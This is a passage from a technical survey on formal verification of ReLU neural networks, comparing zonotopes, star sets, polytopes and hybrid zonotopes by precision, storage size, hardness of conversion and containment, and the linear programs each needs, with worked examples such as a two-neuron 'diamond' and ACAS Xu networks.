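In matrix form, the ReLU relaxation multiplies row i of G by λ, replaces c_i with λc_i + μ, and appends a column with μ in row i and zeros elsewhere. It therefore adds one generator for each neuron whose input can take either sign and none for the others.

Singh and colleagues chose the slope λ to minimize the parallelogram's area. The area is (1 - λ)u(u - l) for λ from 0 to u/(u - l), and λ|l|(u - l) for λ from u/(u - l) to 1. It falls over the first range and rises over the second, so the minimum is |l|u, at λ = u/(u - l). The convex hull of the ReLU graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half that minimum area.

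The factor of two comes from the symmetry of zonotopes. Suppose a convex set symmetric about a point o contains a triangle with corners p, q and r, and o lies inside the triangle. Lines from o to the corners divide the triangle into three parts. The set must also contain the reflected corners p', q' and r', and so the whole hexagon p, r', q, p', r, q'. Lines from o to the hexagon's corners divide it into six triangles. The triangle o, p, r' has the same area as o, p, r, because r and r' are equally far from the line through o and p. Likewise, each of the three parts matches two of the six triangles in area, so the hexagon has twice the area of the original triangle. If o lies outside the original triangle, the symmetric set must be larger still. Any zonotope that encloses the ReLU graph therefore has an area of at least |l|u, however many generators it has.

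### Finishing the diamond

For both neurons of the diamond, l = -2 and u = 2, so λ = ½ and μ = ½. Each parallelogram has area 4, compared with 2 for the triangle around the same graph. The two outputs become

y_1 = ½ + ½α_1 + ½α_2 + ½α_3

y_2 = ½ + ½α_1 - ½α_2 + ½α_4

where α_3 and α_4 are the new variables. The centre is (½, ½), and the four generators are (½, ½), (½, -½), (½, 0) and (0, ½). The smallest possible value of y_1 is ½ - 3/2 = -1 and the largest is 2, and the same holds for y_2.

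The area of a zonotope in the plane is four times the sum of |det(g, h)| over all pairs of generators g and h. One pair here gives ½ and the other five give ¼ each, so the area is 4 × 1.75 = 7. The zonotope is an octagon, the square [-1, 2] × [-1, 2] with its four corners cut off. The exact output is the triangle of area 2.

Symmetry accounts for only part of the difference. By the argument above, any zonotope that contains the exact triangle has area at least 4, and the square with both outputs between 0 and 2 has exactly that area. The rest of the octagon's area comes from relaxing the neurons one at a time and giving each a new independent variable. Singh and colleagues mention minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but they consider this to require too much computation.

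Setting λ = 0 for both neurons gives that square. This setting encloses each ReLU graph in a box of area 8, twice the area of the parallelogram, yet the final output set is smaller. But the square loses the link between outputs and inputs, so it allows y_1 + y_2 to reach 4, while the octagon only allows 3. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls the box and the parallelogram incomparable because the parallelogram includes negative outputs and the box doesn't. Any band with a positive slope includes negative outputs, because it must contain (0, 0) and its lower edge is therefore below zero when x is negative.

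Constraints can remove these impossible values. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) keeps DeepZ's λ and μ, but one version of its method also adds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each neuron that can take either sign. These inequalities cut each parallelogram to the triangle around the ReLU graph. On the diamond, they reduce the output set to a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2).

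| Output set for the diamond | Area | Smallest y_1 | Largest y_1 + y_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact triangle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Parallelograms with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x added | 3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Boxes, λ = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Parallelograms, λ = ½ | 7 | -1 | 3 |

The pentagon's area is 3.5, below the minimum of 4 for a zonotope, so the set with the added constraints is not a zonotope. The constraints also rule out the simple formula for neuron bounds, so Debbas and colleagues have to solve linear programs instead.

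The plain parallelogram remains attractive because computing it for one neuron takes time linear in the number of generators. On a handwritten-digit network with 88,500 hidden neurons, trained to resist small changes to its input, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties in an average of 133 seconds each.

### Shrinking the input set

When a zonotope is too loose to prove safety, a verifier can also shrink the input set and try again. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) does this using the original variables, which still represent the network's inputs after the relaxation, as they do in a star.

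For example, suppose the unsafe outputs are those with y_1 + y_2 ≥ 2.5. The network is safe, since the true maximum is 2, but the octagon reaches 3. On the octagon,

y_1 + y_2 = 1 + α_1 + ½α_3 + ½α_4

Even with α_3 = α_4 = 1, the sum reaches 2.5 only if α_1 ≥ ½. The program can therefore discard every input with α_1 < ½, and the remaining inputs still form a box. On this smaller box, both neurons range over [-½, 2], so λ rises to 0.8 and μ falls to 0.2. The new upper bound on y_1 + y_2 is 2.4, which is below 2.5, so the network is safe.

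One round of this refinement was enough here, but in general Koller and colleagues also split the input set. Their method uses only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

### Approximating the cut

Another option is to split at zero anyway and replace each piece with a zonotope. In *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020) enclose each piece by shortening the original zonotope's generators as far as their formula allows. In their example, the zonotope has centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5), and only its second coordinate changes sign. The generator (2, 3) shrinks to three quarters of its length for the positive piece and to five twelfths for the negative piece.

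The formula tests one generator and one coordinate at a time, and on the diamond it shortens neither generator. Starting from the corner with x_1 = 2, moving the full length of either generator only brings x_1 down to 0, so neither can cross the cut alone. The enclosure of the positive piece is then the entire diamond, with area 8 and values down to -2, which is worse than the octagon. Kopetzki and Günnemann also use linear programs to construct zonotopes inside each piece. These contain only outputs that the network can produce, so they can reveal a violation but can't prove safety.

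Polynomial zonotopes also need not be convex. They allow products and powers of the variables, so their boundaries can curve. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) approximates ReLU by a quadratic function and adds the approximation error. On [-2, 2], one of its formulas gives (x + 2)²/8, which is never below ReLU and exceeds it by at most ½. The curved band has area 2, half that of the parallelogram, but still includes outputs as low as -½. The formula becomes less accurate when one of |l| and u is much larger than the other.

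### Constrained and hybrid zonotopes

Constrained zonotopes, which Scott and colleagues introduced in 2016, make the cut exact by adding linear equations on α. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (Raghuraman and Koeln, 2020) proves that one new variable and one equation are enough to cut a zonotope with a half-space. For the positive half of the diamond, the formula gives α_3 = α_1 + α_2 - 1, with a zero column for α_3 in G. Since α_3 can't be less than -1, α_1 + α_2 can't be less than 0, which is the same constraint as in the star. Koller and colleagues note that slack variables like α_3 make equations and inequalities interchangeable here, and that constraints on the box allow a zonotope to represent any convex polytope. A constrained zonotope is therefore equivalent to a star, and exact analysis with it splits in the same way. *Constrained Feedforward Neural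 Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that a layer of n neurons turns one constrained zonotope into a union of up to 2^n.

Hybrid zonotopes store such a union as a single object by adding binary variables, which can only be -1 or 1. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) constructs the ReLU graph on [-a, a] from the parallelogram with corners (-a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a), two of whose sides are the straight parts of the graph. The paper intersects this parallelogram with two shifted copies, each touching it along only one of those sides, and a binary variable selects the copy. One binary variable per neuron is enough to represent a whole network exactly, so the description grows linearly with the number of neurons. But a hybrid zonotope with k binary variables is still a union of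 up to 2^k constrained zonotopes, and a test against the unsafe set may have to search through them. As a compromise, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the exact graph for a chosen number of neurons and uses the triangle for the others, which removes their binary variables.

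## How much each representation has to store

A program stores a set as matrices and vectors, so the size of each representation is the number of entries in them. In a layer of n neurons, each point in a set has n coordinates.

| Representation | What the program stores | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace polytope with f inequalities | A and d | f(n + 1) |
| Vertex description with k corners | The corners | kn |
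| Zonotope with g generators | c and G | n(g + 1) |
| Star set with m predicate variables and p constraints | c, V, C and d | n(m + 1) + p(m + 1) |

Each inequality of a polytope has n coefficients, one for every neuron, while each constraint of a star has only m, one for every predicate variable. Stars are therefore compact when a wide layer follows a small input.

### A layer of 50 neurons

The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network receives a five-dimensional box and has 50 neurons. Before any split, the star has n = 50, m = 5 and p = 10, so it takes 50 × 6 + 10 × 6 = 360 numbers. Each split adds one row of six numbers, so the star takes 360 + 6s numbers after s splits. The zonotope has the same centre and matrix, but its box constraints are not stored, so it takes 300 numbers.

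If the weight matrix is injective, storing the image of the box as a halfspace polytope takes the 45 equations mentioned earlier and 10 inequalities for its sides. Each of these 55 rows has 51 entries, which makes 2,805 numbers, or 5,100 if the program stores each equation as two inequalities. Storing the image's 32 corners takes 1,600 numbers.

The 45 equations also delay the growth that elimination can cause. As long as the remaining neurons still determine all five inputs, the program can take the substitution shortcut, which uses up one equation. The equation x_i = 0 then replaces it, so each split adds only one row of 51 numbers.

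The number of corners can grow faster than the number of inequalities. By the upper bound theorem for polytopes, a five-dimensional polytope with f facets has at most 2·C(f - 3, 2) corners, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 original inequalities and 25 splits, f is at most 35, so the polytope has at most 992 corners.

| Representation | Before any split | After 25 splits |
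|---|---|---|
| Star set | 360 | 510 |
| Zonotope | 300 | Usually impossible |
| Halfspace polytope | 2,805 | 4,080 |
| Vertex description | 1,600 | Up to 49,600 |

The polytope here needs about eight times as much storage as the star, a modest difference. The difference can become enormous when a map reduces the set's dimension and the program has to find the facets of the image.

### Exponential gaps

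The n-dimensional cube has 2n facets but 2^n corners. In 50 dimensions, that means 100 inequalities or more than 10^15 corners.

The cross-polytope reverses these numbers. It contains all points with |x_1| + ... + |x_n| ≤ 1, so it is a diamond in the plane and an octahedron in three dimensions. It has 2n corners, at 1 and -1 on each axis. Writing it without absolute values takes 2^n inequalities, one of the form ±x_1 ± ... ± x_n ≤ 1 for each choice of signs, and none of them is redundant.

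A star can describe the n-dimensional cross-polytope with 2n variables and 2n + 1 constraints. Each coordinate is the difference of two non-negative variables, x_i = β_i - γ_i, and all 2n variables add up to at most 1. In 50 dimensions, storing this star takes 15,251 numbers.

Some zonotopes have both many facets and many corners. Each facet of an n-dimensional zonotope is parallel to n - 1 independent generators. Any n - 1 generators fix at most one direction perpendicular to them all, and the zonotope has one facet at each end of that direction. A zonotope with g generators therefore has at most 2·C(g, n - 1) facets, a bound also used in *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019). For 50 generators in five dimensions, the bound is 460,600 facets, and a lemma in *Convex Combinatorial Optimization* gives a bound of 463,052 corners.

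These dimensions are realistic. An ACAS Xu network has five outputs. DeepZ adds a generator for every neuron whose input can be positive or negative, so 45 such neurons are enough to reach 50 generators.

| Set | Inequalities | Corners | Numbers in a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 50 dimensions | 100 | 2^50 | 7,650 |
| Cross-polytope, 50 dimensions | 2^50 | 100 | 15,251 |
| Zonotope, 5 dimensions, 50 generators | Up to 460,600 | Up to 463,052 | 5,355 |

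The zonotope itself takes only 255 numbers, while its inequalities could take almost 2.8 million.

### Turning either description into a star

A star can be built from whichever polytope description is smaller. Converting f inequalities to a star only requires adding c = 0 and the identity matrix for V, which takes n(n + 1) extra numbers. A bounded polytope in n dimensions has at least n + 1 inequalities, so the star always takes less than twice as many numbers to store as the inequalities alone.

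If the program starts from k corners, it can use a construction from *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes* (Tiwary, 2008), which represents any polytope with k corners as the image of a simplex, the (k - 1)-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. In star form, the centre is the last corner v_k, the columns of V are the differences v_1 - v_k, ..., v_(k-1) - v_k, and the constraints are α_j ≥ 0 for every j and α_1 + ... + α_(k-1) ≤ 1. This star has k - 1 variables and k constraints.

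For the 32 corners of the 50-neuron layer, c and V together take 1,600 numbers, the same as a list of the corners. The constraints add 1,024 more if the program stores every zero, but only 63 of those are non-zero. With many corners in few dimensions, the zeros can take far more space than the corners, so the claim that a star is never much larger than the vertex description depends on sparse storage, which omits the zeros.

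### Polytopes with no small star

A polytope's extension complexity is the smallest number of constraints a star needs to describe it. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization* (Fiorini, Massar and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the smallest number of facets of any polytope Q whose linear image is the original polytope. In a star, Q is the set of allowed α. The constructions above show that extension complexity never exceeds the number of facets or corners of the original polytope.

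A star can need far fewer constraints than its set has corners or facets. Kwan, Sauermann and Zhao (2020) proved in *Extension complexity of low-dimensional polytopes* that a polygon whose k corners lie on a circle needs at most 24√k constraints. For 10,000 corners, this is 2,400 constraints instead of 10,000. But fewer constraints don't guarantee less storage. A bounded star with 2,400 constraints can have up to 2,399 variables, and would then take about 5.8 million numbers with the zeros written out, compared with 30,000 for the polygon's own inequalities.

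Other polytopes have an extension complexity equal to their number of facets, so a star needs at least as many constraints as a halfspace description. *Extension complexity of polytopes with few vertices or facets* (2016) proves that such polytopes exist. By its formula, one of them has five dimensions and 11 facets, so no star can describe it with fewer than 11 constraints.

Fiorini and colleagues found polytopes, including the correlation polytope, for which even the smallest star is exponentially large. The correlation polytope is the convex hull of 2^n matrices, one for each string b of n zeros and ones. The matrix for b is n × n and has b_i b_j in row i and column j.

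The proof uses the slack of each inequality at each corner, which is the difference between the inequality's two sides there. The slack is zero if the corner lies on the inequality's boundary and positive otherwise. The slack matrix lists these values, with one row for each inequality and one column for each corner. Mihalis Yannakakis had proved that a star with r constraints exists exactly when the slack matrix is a sum of r matrices, each the product of one non-negative column and one non-negative row.

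For the correlation polytope, every string a gives an inequality whose slack at the corner for b is (1 - a·b)², where a·b counts the positions in which both strings have a 1. The slack is zero exactly when a·b = 1. In each of the r matrices, the positive entries fill a rectangle, meaning every position where a chosen set of rows meets a chosen set of columns. The matrices have no negative entries to cancel the positive ones, so no rectangle can contain a pair with a·b = 1.

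Together, the rectangles must cover every pair with a·b = 0. There are 3^n such pairs, since each position can hold 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. Volker Kaibel and Stefan Weltge later showed that one rectangle can cover at most 2^n of them, so r is at least (3/2)^n. For n = 50, the polytope has 1,275 distinct coordinates, and every star that represents it has more than 637 million constraints.

A polytope with extension complexity above N + p can't appear as a single piece in the exact analysis of a network with N neurons whose input set has p inequalities. Each piece is a star whose constraints come from the input set and the splits, which add at most one constraint per neuron.

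### How hard it is to leave the star form

The number of corners of a cube grows exponentially with its dimension, so listing them all takes exponential time. Researchers therefore ask whether vertex enumeration can run in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output.

*Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard* (Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues, 2008) proves that listing the vertices of an unbounded polyhedron is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. The proof starts from a directed graph with weighted edges. It shows that deciding whether a list of the graph's negative-weight cycles is incomplete is NP-complete, then constructs a polyhedron whose vertices match those cycles one for one.

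That polyhedron is generally unbounded. Khachiyan and colleagues leave open the bounded case, which is the one that arises in neural network verification, and *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) still describes it as open. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2008), in *Characterization of the vertices and extreme directions of the negative cycle polyhedron*, extended the hardness result to unbounded polyhedra whose corners have only the coordinates 0 and 1. Efficient algorithms exist for bounded polytopes with such corners.

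Kochdumper and Althoff write that converting between inequalities and corners takes time polynomial in the number of corners. This is reasonable in a fixed dimension but too strong in general. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) uses an algorithm by Bernard Chazelle that takes on the order of f log f + f^⌊d/2⌋ steps for f inequalities in d dimensions. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, this grows only as f², so one conversion is practical, but a polytope program may have to convert at layer after layer. With 784 pixels as inputs, the starting box alone has 2^784 corners.

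*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) avoids repeated conversion by storing all the faces of a polytope, from corners to facets, and updating them at each split. Like a star program, this method stores a piece of the input set together with the affine map to the current layer. A d-dimensional box has 3^d faces, counting the box itself (243 in five dimensions), so the method also needs a small input dimension.

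Tiwary showed that computing the facets of a bounded polytope's projection from the polytope's inequalities is NP-hard, and so is computing the projection's vertices. Computing the facets and vertices together is exactly as hard as vertex enumeration. These results concern projections that can remove many dimensions at once, whereas Fourier-Motzkin elimination can remove a single variable in polynomial time.

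Tiwary also gives an efficient algorithm for finding the projection's facets when no projection direction is parallel to a face of the polytope. Randomly chosen directions almost always meet this condition, but the directions along which ReLU projects usually don't. For example, suppose an earlier split has left a full-dimensional piece with a facet on x_j = 0. Setting another neuron x_i to zero projects the piece along the x_i axis, which is parallel to that facet.

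A star program never has to compute the projection, but it may have to check whether one set contains another. Tiwary's theorem implies that deciding whether a star contains a halfspace polytope is hard in general. Every halfspace polytope is a star, so deciding whether a star contains another star is also hard. The polytope algorithm that deletes a flattened half when the positive half contains it therefore has no efficient exact counterpart for arbitrary stars.

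### Growth during exact analysis

These sizes are for one set, but exact analysis can produce up to 2^N sets for N neurons in any of these representations. Tran and colleagues prove a bound of this order for stars. A single layer that copies N inputs, each between -1 and 1, produces 2^N sets because the inputs can take every combination of signs. Yang and colleagues say that the number of output sets equals the number of linear regions, which are the largest convex parts of the input set on which the network is affine.

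The limit is much lower when the input dimension is small. The 50 neurons in a layer cut a five-dimensional piece of the input set with at most 50 hyperplanes, which divide it into at most C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + ... + C(50, 5) = 2,369,936 parts. Over six layers, the limit is about 1.8 × 10^38 pieces, which is far below 2^300 but still much too large to be a practical guarantee.

Each split adds one constraint and no variables to each of the two resulting stars, so Tran and colleagues' bound on the number of constraints in a star is linear in the number of neurons, N. An ACAS Xu star has at most 10 + 300 constraints. Storing one at a layer of 50 neurons takes at most 2,160 numbers, or about 17 kilobytes at eight bytes per number.

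Many of these constraints can be redundant. In the earlier two-neuron example, each of the four final stars had six constraints, but three are enough to describe its triangular quarter of the input square. The program keeps the other three in memory and passes them on to every later piece unless it removes them, which generally requires solving linear programs.

The order in which a program processes stars also affects how much memory it needs. If it always takes the newest star off its waiting list, it holds at most one waiting star for each split on the current path, plus the star it is processing. For an ACAS Xu network, that is at most 301 stars, or about 5 megabytes, regardless of how many stars the program processes in total.

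Tran and colleagues' program instead finishes each layer before starting the next, so it holds all of that layer's stars in memory at once. On a handwritten-digit network with 140 neurons, it ran out of memory when each normalized pixel value could change by more than 0.0058. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the number of sets, but each set is also much larger than on ACAS Xu. A 784-dimensional box has 1,568 constraints, which take up 1,230,880 numbers if the program stores the zeros.

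### Why the number of variables stays fixed

When the weights are fixed, exact analysis never needs a new variable, because the network is affine in its inputs on each piece. *NNV3* includes a variant called ModelStar for weights that can vary within an interval, and its stars gain dimensions when a wide layer or several layers have such weights.

Over-approximation with stars keeps a single set, but the number of variables is no longer fixed. For each neuron whose input can take either sign, Tran and colleagues' approximate method adds one variable for the output and three constraints for the triangle around the ReLU graph. A star that starts with m_0 variables and p_0 constraints can reach m_0 + N variables and p_0 + 3N constraints.

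An approximate star for an ACAS Xu network has at most 305 variables and 910 constraints. At the five outputs, a star of that size takes 279,990 numbers, about as many as 148 exact stars of the largest possible size. A DeepZ zonotope with the same 305 variables takes 1,530 numbers, because its variables are constrained only by a fixed box, which doesn't need to be stored.

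## Which questions need a linear program

A verifier also has to determine how large or small a neuron's value can get within a stored set, whether the set is empty, and whether it touches the unsafe set. Some verifiers must also check whether one set contains another. A short sum is enough to answer some of these questions, others need a linear program (LP), and a few have no known efficient method.

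### Neuron bounds on a zonotope

The neuron bounds of a zonotope, c_i ± Σ_j |G_ij|, are a special case of a formula for the maximum of v·x in any direction v. With generators g_1, ..., g_k,

v·x = v·c + α_1(v·g_1) + ... + α_k(v·g_k)

Each α_j varies independently between -1 and 1, so the maximum is

v·c + Σ_j |v·g_j|

If v is the i-th unit vector, v·g_j is the matrix entry G_ij and the maximum is the upper bound of neuron i. Bak and colleagues use the same method, but equation 2 of their paper misprints the terms of the maximizing point as ±v_j. Each term should be the generator g_j if v·g_j ≥ 0 and -g_j otherwise.

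The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons. With five generators, computing all 100 lower and upper bounds takes only 250 absolute values and some additions.

The derivation breaks down once a constraint links two of the α_j, because the program can no longer choose them separately. To see this on the diamond, give its layer a third neuron with weights 3 and 1 and bias 3:

x_3 = 3 + 3α_1 + α_2

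Over the whole input square, the formula gives bounds of -1 and 7. The lower bound needs α_1 = α_2 = -1, but the positive half of the diamond only allows α_1 + α_2 ≥ 0.

### The same bounds on a polytope or a star

On the positive half, the star's linear program minimizes 3α_1 + α_2 subject to α_1 + α_2 ≥ 0, with both variables between -1 and 1. These constraints describe a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, -1) and (-1, 1), where the objective equals 4, 2 and -2. The minimum is -2, so x_3 is at least 1 on this half and needs no split. The zonotope formula ignores the cut and gives a lower bound of -1 for x_3, so it can't rule out a split.

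There is also a proof of this minimum that doesn't use the corners:

3α_1 + α_2 = (α_1 + α_2) + 2α_1 ≥ 0 + 2(-1) = -2

Adding 1 times the constraint α_1 + α_2 ≥ 0 to 2 times the constraint α_1 ≥ -1 gives 3α_1 + α_2 ≥ -2. LP solvers normally return such multipliers, called the dual solution, along with the minimum.

A halfspace polytope also needs two LPs per neuron, but each LP has one variable per neuron in the layer (n), while a star's LP has one per predicate variable (m). In exact analysis, m is the number of network inputs that vary.

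| Layer, before any split | LP for a polytope | LP for a star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 50 neurons | 50 variables, 10 inequalities, 45 equations | 5 variables, 10 inequalities |
| 784 pixels, 50 neurons | 50 variables, possibly more than 10^78 inequalities | 784 variables, 1,568 inequalities |

In the first row, the star's LP has a tenth as many variables. A good solver can narrow this gap by using the 45 equations to eliminate 45 variables. The resulting LP is the same as the star's, written in different coordinates.

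With 784 pixels, the star now has more variables than the polytope, but the number of inequalities still rules out the polytope. The image of the pixel box is a zonotope with 784 generators in 50 dimensions, and the facet bound 2·C(784, 49) is about 5 × 10^78. If the image needed only a few inequalities, the polytope's LP would be smaller than the star's.

Over-approximation makes the star's LPs larger too, because each relaxed neuron adds a variable and three constraints. At the last neuron of an ACAS Xu network, the LP can have 304 variables and 907 constraints, compared with five variables and at most 309 constraints in exact analysis.

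### Counting the linear programs

When a star enters a layer of n neurons, Tran and colleagues' program computes the range of every neuron. They count n linear programs (LPs) for this step, but finding both a lower and an upper bound for each neuron takes 2n. A layer of 50 neurons therefore needs 100 LPs, and one path through six such layers needs 600.

The program then reuses these ranges for every piece the star splits into within the layer, although they may no longer be tight for those pieces. In the example, x_3 ranges from -1 to 7 on entry, so the program would split the positive half at x_3 = 0. But x_3 is at least 1 in that half, so the negative part is an empty star, which the program must either detect with another LP or carry along.

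Computing fresh bounds for every neuron on every piece avoids these empty stars but takes more LPs. If every neuron splits every piece, a network with N neurons has 1 + 2 + ... + 2^(N-1) = 2^N - 1 pieces to bound, and each takes two LPs. Testing the 2^N final pieces against an unsafe set takes one LP each, for a total of 3 × 2^N - 2. The original two-neuron diamond takes six LPs for bounds and four for the final tests.

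The count in Theorem 1 of Tran and colleagues' star paper includes only the final tests. In the worst case, verification is equivalent to solving 2^N feasibility problems, each with N + p + s constraints in m variables, where p is the number of constraints on the input star and s is the number in the safety specification. For an ACAS Xu network with s = 1, each problem has up to 311 constraints in five variables.

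A program could skip the bounds and test all 2^N sign patterns. Computing the bounds at most triples the number of LPs, and it avoids testing patterns that never occur. On Bak and colleagues' instance with 338,600 paths, computing both bounds for all 300 neurons takes at most 203 million LPs. The actual number is lower because many paths share their first neurons, and later programs avoid many of the remaining LPs by first trying bounds that take less computation.

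A verification tool can also test directly which signs x_i can take. It makes two copies of the star, adds x_i ≤ 0 to one and x_i ≥ 0 to the other, and checks whether each copy is empty. This also takes two LPs, but it doesn't give the bounds that the triangle over-approximation needs.

### Emptiness and the unsafe set

A zonotope is never empty, because it always contains its centre. Checking whether a halfspace polytope or a star is empty requires solving one linear feasibility problem, with n variables for the polytope and m for the star.

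If the unsafe set is a single half-space, the zonotope formula also determines whether the two sets intersect. With more inequalities, the verifier must check whether some point in the zonotope satisfies all of them at once. Suppose the diamond is represented as a zonotope and the unsafe outputs are those with x_1 ≥ 1.5 and x_2 ≥ 1.5. Both coordinates reach 2 somewhere on the diamond, so neither inequality alone rules out an intersection. Together, they require x_1 + x_2 ≥ 3, but x_1 + x_2 = 2α_1 is at most 2, so the sets don't intersect. The formula for the direction (1, 1) would show this, but the verifier needs an LP to find that direction.

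The s extra constraints in Theorem 1 match an unsafe set described by s inequalities, as in Bak and colleagues' definition. Tran and colleagues instead use the s inequalities to describe the safe outputs. An output is then unsafe if it violates any one of them, so the unsafe set is a union of s half-spaces. Checking each star therefore takes s smaller LPs, one per half-space, instead of a single LP.

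### Containment

Testing each safe inequality separately checks whether the star lies inside the safe polytope. This is easy because the polytope is given as a list of inequalities. For each one, the test uses a linear program to maximize the left-hand side over the star, then compares the maximum with the right-hand side. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, give this test for inner sets that are polytopes or stars, which they call AH-polytopes. They also show how to combine the linear programs into one, but note that solving them separately is often more efficient.

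The containment test in Tran and colleagues' parallel polytope algorithm can require about 100 linear programs per split in a 50-neuron layer with five inputs, because the 45 equations count as 90 inequalities. The test can stop at the first inequality that fails.

When the outer set is a star, however, containment requires that for every α allowed in the inner set, some β allowed in the outer star gives the same point. This can't be written directly as one LP. Tiwary's theorem already implied that the general case is hard. Kulmburg and Althoff showed in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (2021) that it remains hard even if both sets are zonotopes, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

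A negative answer is still easy to check with one LP. Given a point x of the inner zonotope, the LP minimizes the largest |γ_j| over all coefficients γ with c + Gγ = x, where c is the center of the outer zonotope and G is its generator matrix. The point x lies outside the outer zonotope if the minimum is above 1 or no such γ exists. Kulmburg and Althoff also give exact containment algorithms that run in polynomial time if the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is fixed.

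Fixing the dimension helps only to a limited extent. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the dimension if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability problems. If it holds, enumerating the vertices is close to the best possible method.

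Their proof uses a direct link between zonotopes and ReLU networks. Let Z contain all sums t_1a_1 + ... + t_ka_k with every t_j between 0 and 1, which is a zonotope up to a shift of the centre. To maximize x·z over the points z of Z, set t_j = 1 whenever a_j·x is positive and t_j = 0 otherwise. The maximum is

max(a_1·x, 0) + ... + max(a_k·x, 0)

The maximum of x·z over all points z in a zonotope Z is the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input x. A second zonotope Z' contains Z exactly when the maximum for Z' is at least as large in every direction x. Subtracting the maximum for Z' from the maximum for Z gives another network with one hidden layer, so checking whether Z' contains Z is a network verification problem, where the property to verify is that the output is never positive.

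### Partial tests, and whether they would help

Sadraddini and Tedrake offer an LP for checking whether one star contains another. It searches for a single affine map that takes every α of the inner star to a suitable β for the outer one. Finding such a map proves containment, but failing to find one usually leaves the question open, because different α might need different maps.

The test becomes exact if the inner star's constraints describe a full-dimensional set and the columns of the outer star's V are linearly independent, so that each point of the outer star has only one β. The first-layer stars of an ACAS Xu network normally have linearly independent columns, since their V is 50 × 5. A star program could therefore delete contained pieces there too.

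In wide layers, the containment test would rarely find a set to delete, so a star program loses little by leaving it out. For the flattened half to lie inside the positive half, the set before the split must contain, for every point with x_i < 0, the same point with x_i replaced by zero. These two points agree on every neuron except i. With five inputs and 50 neurons, any two points normally differ on at least one of the other 49 neurons until earlier splits have set nearly all of those neurons to zero. The diamond has only two neurons for two inputs, which is why both of its flattened halves could be deleted.

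An approximate containment test wouldn't justify deleting a piece. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a sampling algorithm that either finds a point of a zonotope outside a given convex set or reports that the zonotope fits once the set is enlarged by a factor on the order of √(d/log d), where d is the dimension. A piece that fits only inside the enlarged set may contain outputs that are in none of the program's other pieces.

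### Drawing a set

To draw a star in the plane, the code first selects two outputs by keeping the matching entries of c and rows of V. It then finds the corners of the resulting two-dimensional star by solving LPs. Maximizing in any direction gives one corner. For each pair of neighbouring corners found so far, the code maximizes perpendicular to the line between them, which either finds another corner beyond the line or confirms that the line is an edge. A polygon with k corners takes about 2k LPs.

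The same procedure works for a halfspace polytope without eliminating its other coordinates. For a zonotope, sorting the generators by angle gives the corners without an LP.

### When an LP answer counts as proof

LP solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, and they accept solutions that violate the constraints slightly. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) describes a problem on which many leading solvers failed, even though it has small integer coefficients and solutions. Some of the problem's variables are restricted to integers, but the paper traces such failures to the LP routines inside the solvers.

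If a neuron bound is slightly too loose, the verifier may make an unnecessary split, which wastes time but doesn't remove any outputs. If the bound is too tight, the verifier may drop a branch that exists and miss a violation. It may also wrongly conclude that a star doesn't touch the unsafe set. A reported violation is easier to check, because the verifier can run the network on the input it found.

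The multipliers offer a way to check a bound without trusting the solver. Suppose the LP minimizes w·α subject to Cα ≤ d, with every α_j between -1 and 1. Take any list y of non-negative multipliers, one for each row of C. Since y·(d - Cα) can't be negative,

w·α ≥ (w + Cᵀy)·α - y·d ≥ -Σ_j |r_j| - y·d, where r = w + Cᵀy

This holds even if y is a poor approximation of the best multipliers. In the example, w = (3, 1), and the cut is the row (-1, -1) with d = 0. The best multiplier is 1, which gives r = (2, 0) and the bound -2. If the solver returned 0.9, r would be (2.1, 0.1) and the bound would be -2.2, so x_3 ≥ 0.8, which still rules out the split. A multiplier of 0 gives -4, the same bound as the zonotope formula.

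The same inequality can prove that a set is empty. With w = 0, the left side is zero, so if the right side is positive, no α satisfies the constraints. For the diamond and the unsafe set defined by x_1 ≥ 1.5 and x_2 ≥ 1.5, multipliers of 1 on both inequalities give r = (-2, 0) and y·d = -3. The right side is then 3 - 2 = 1, so the diamond does not intersect the unsafe set.

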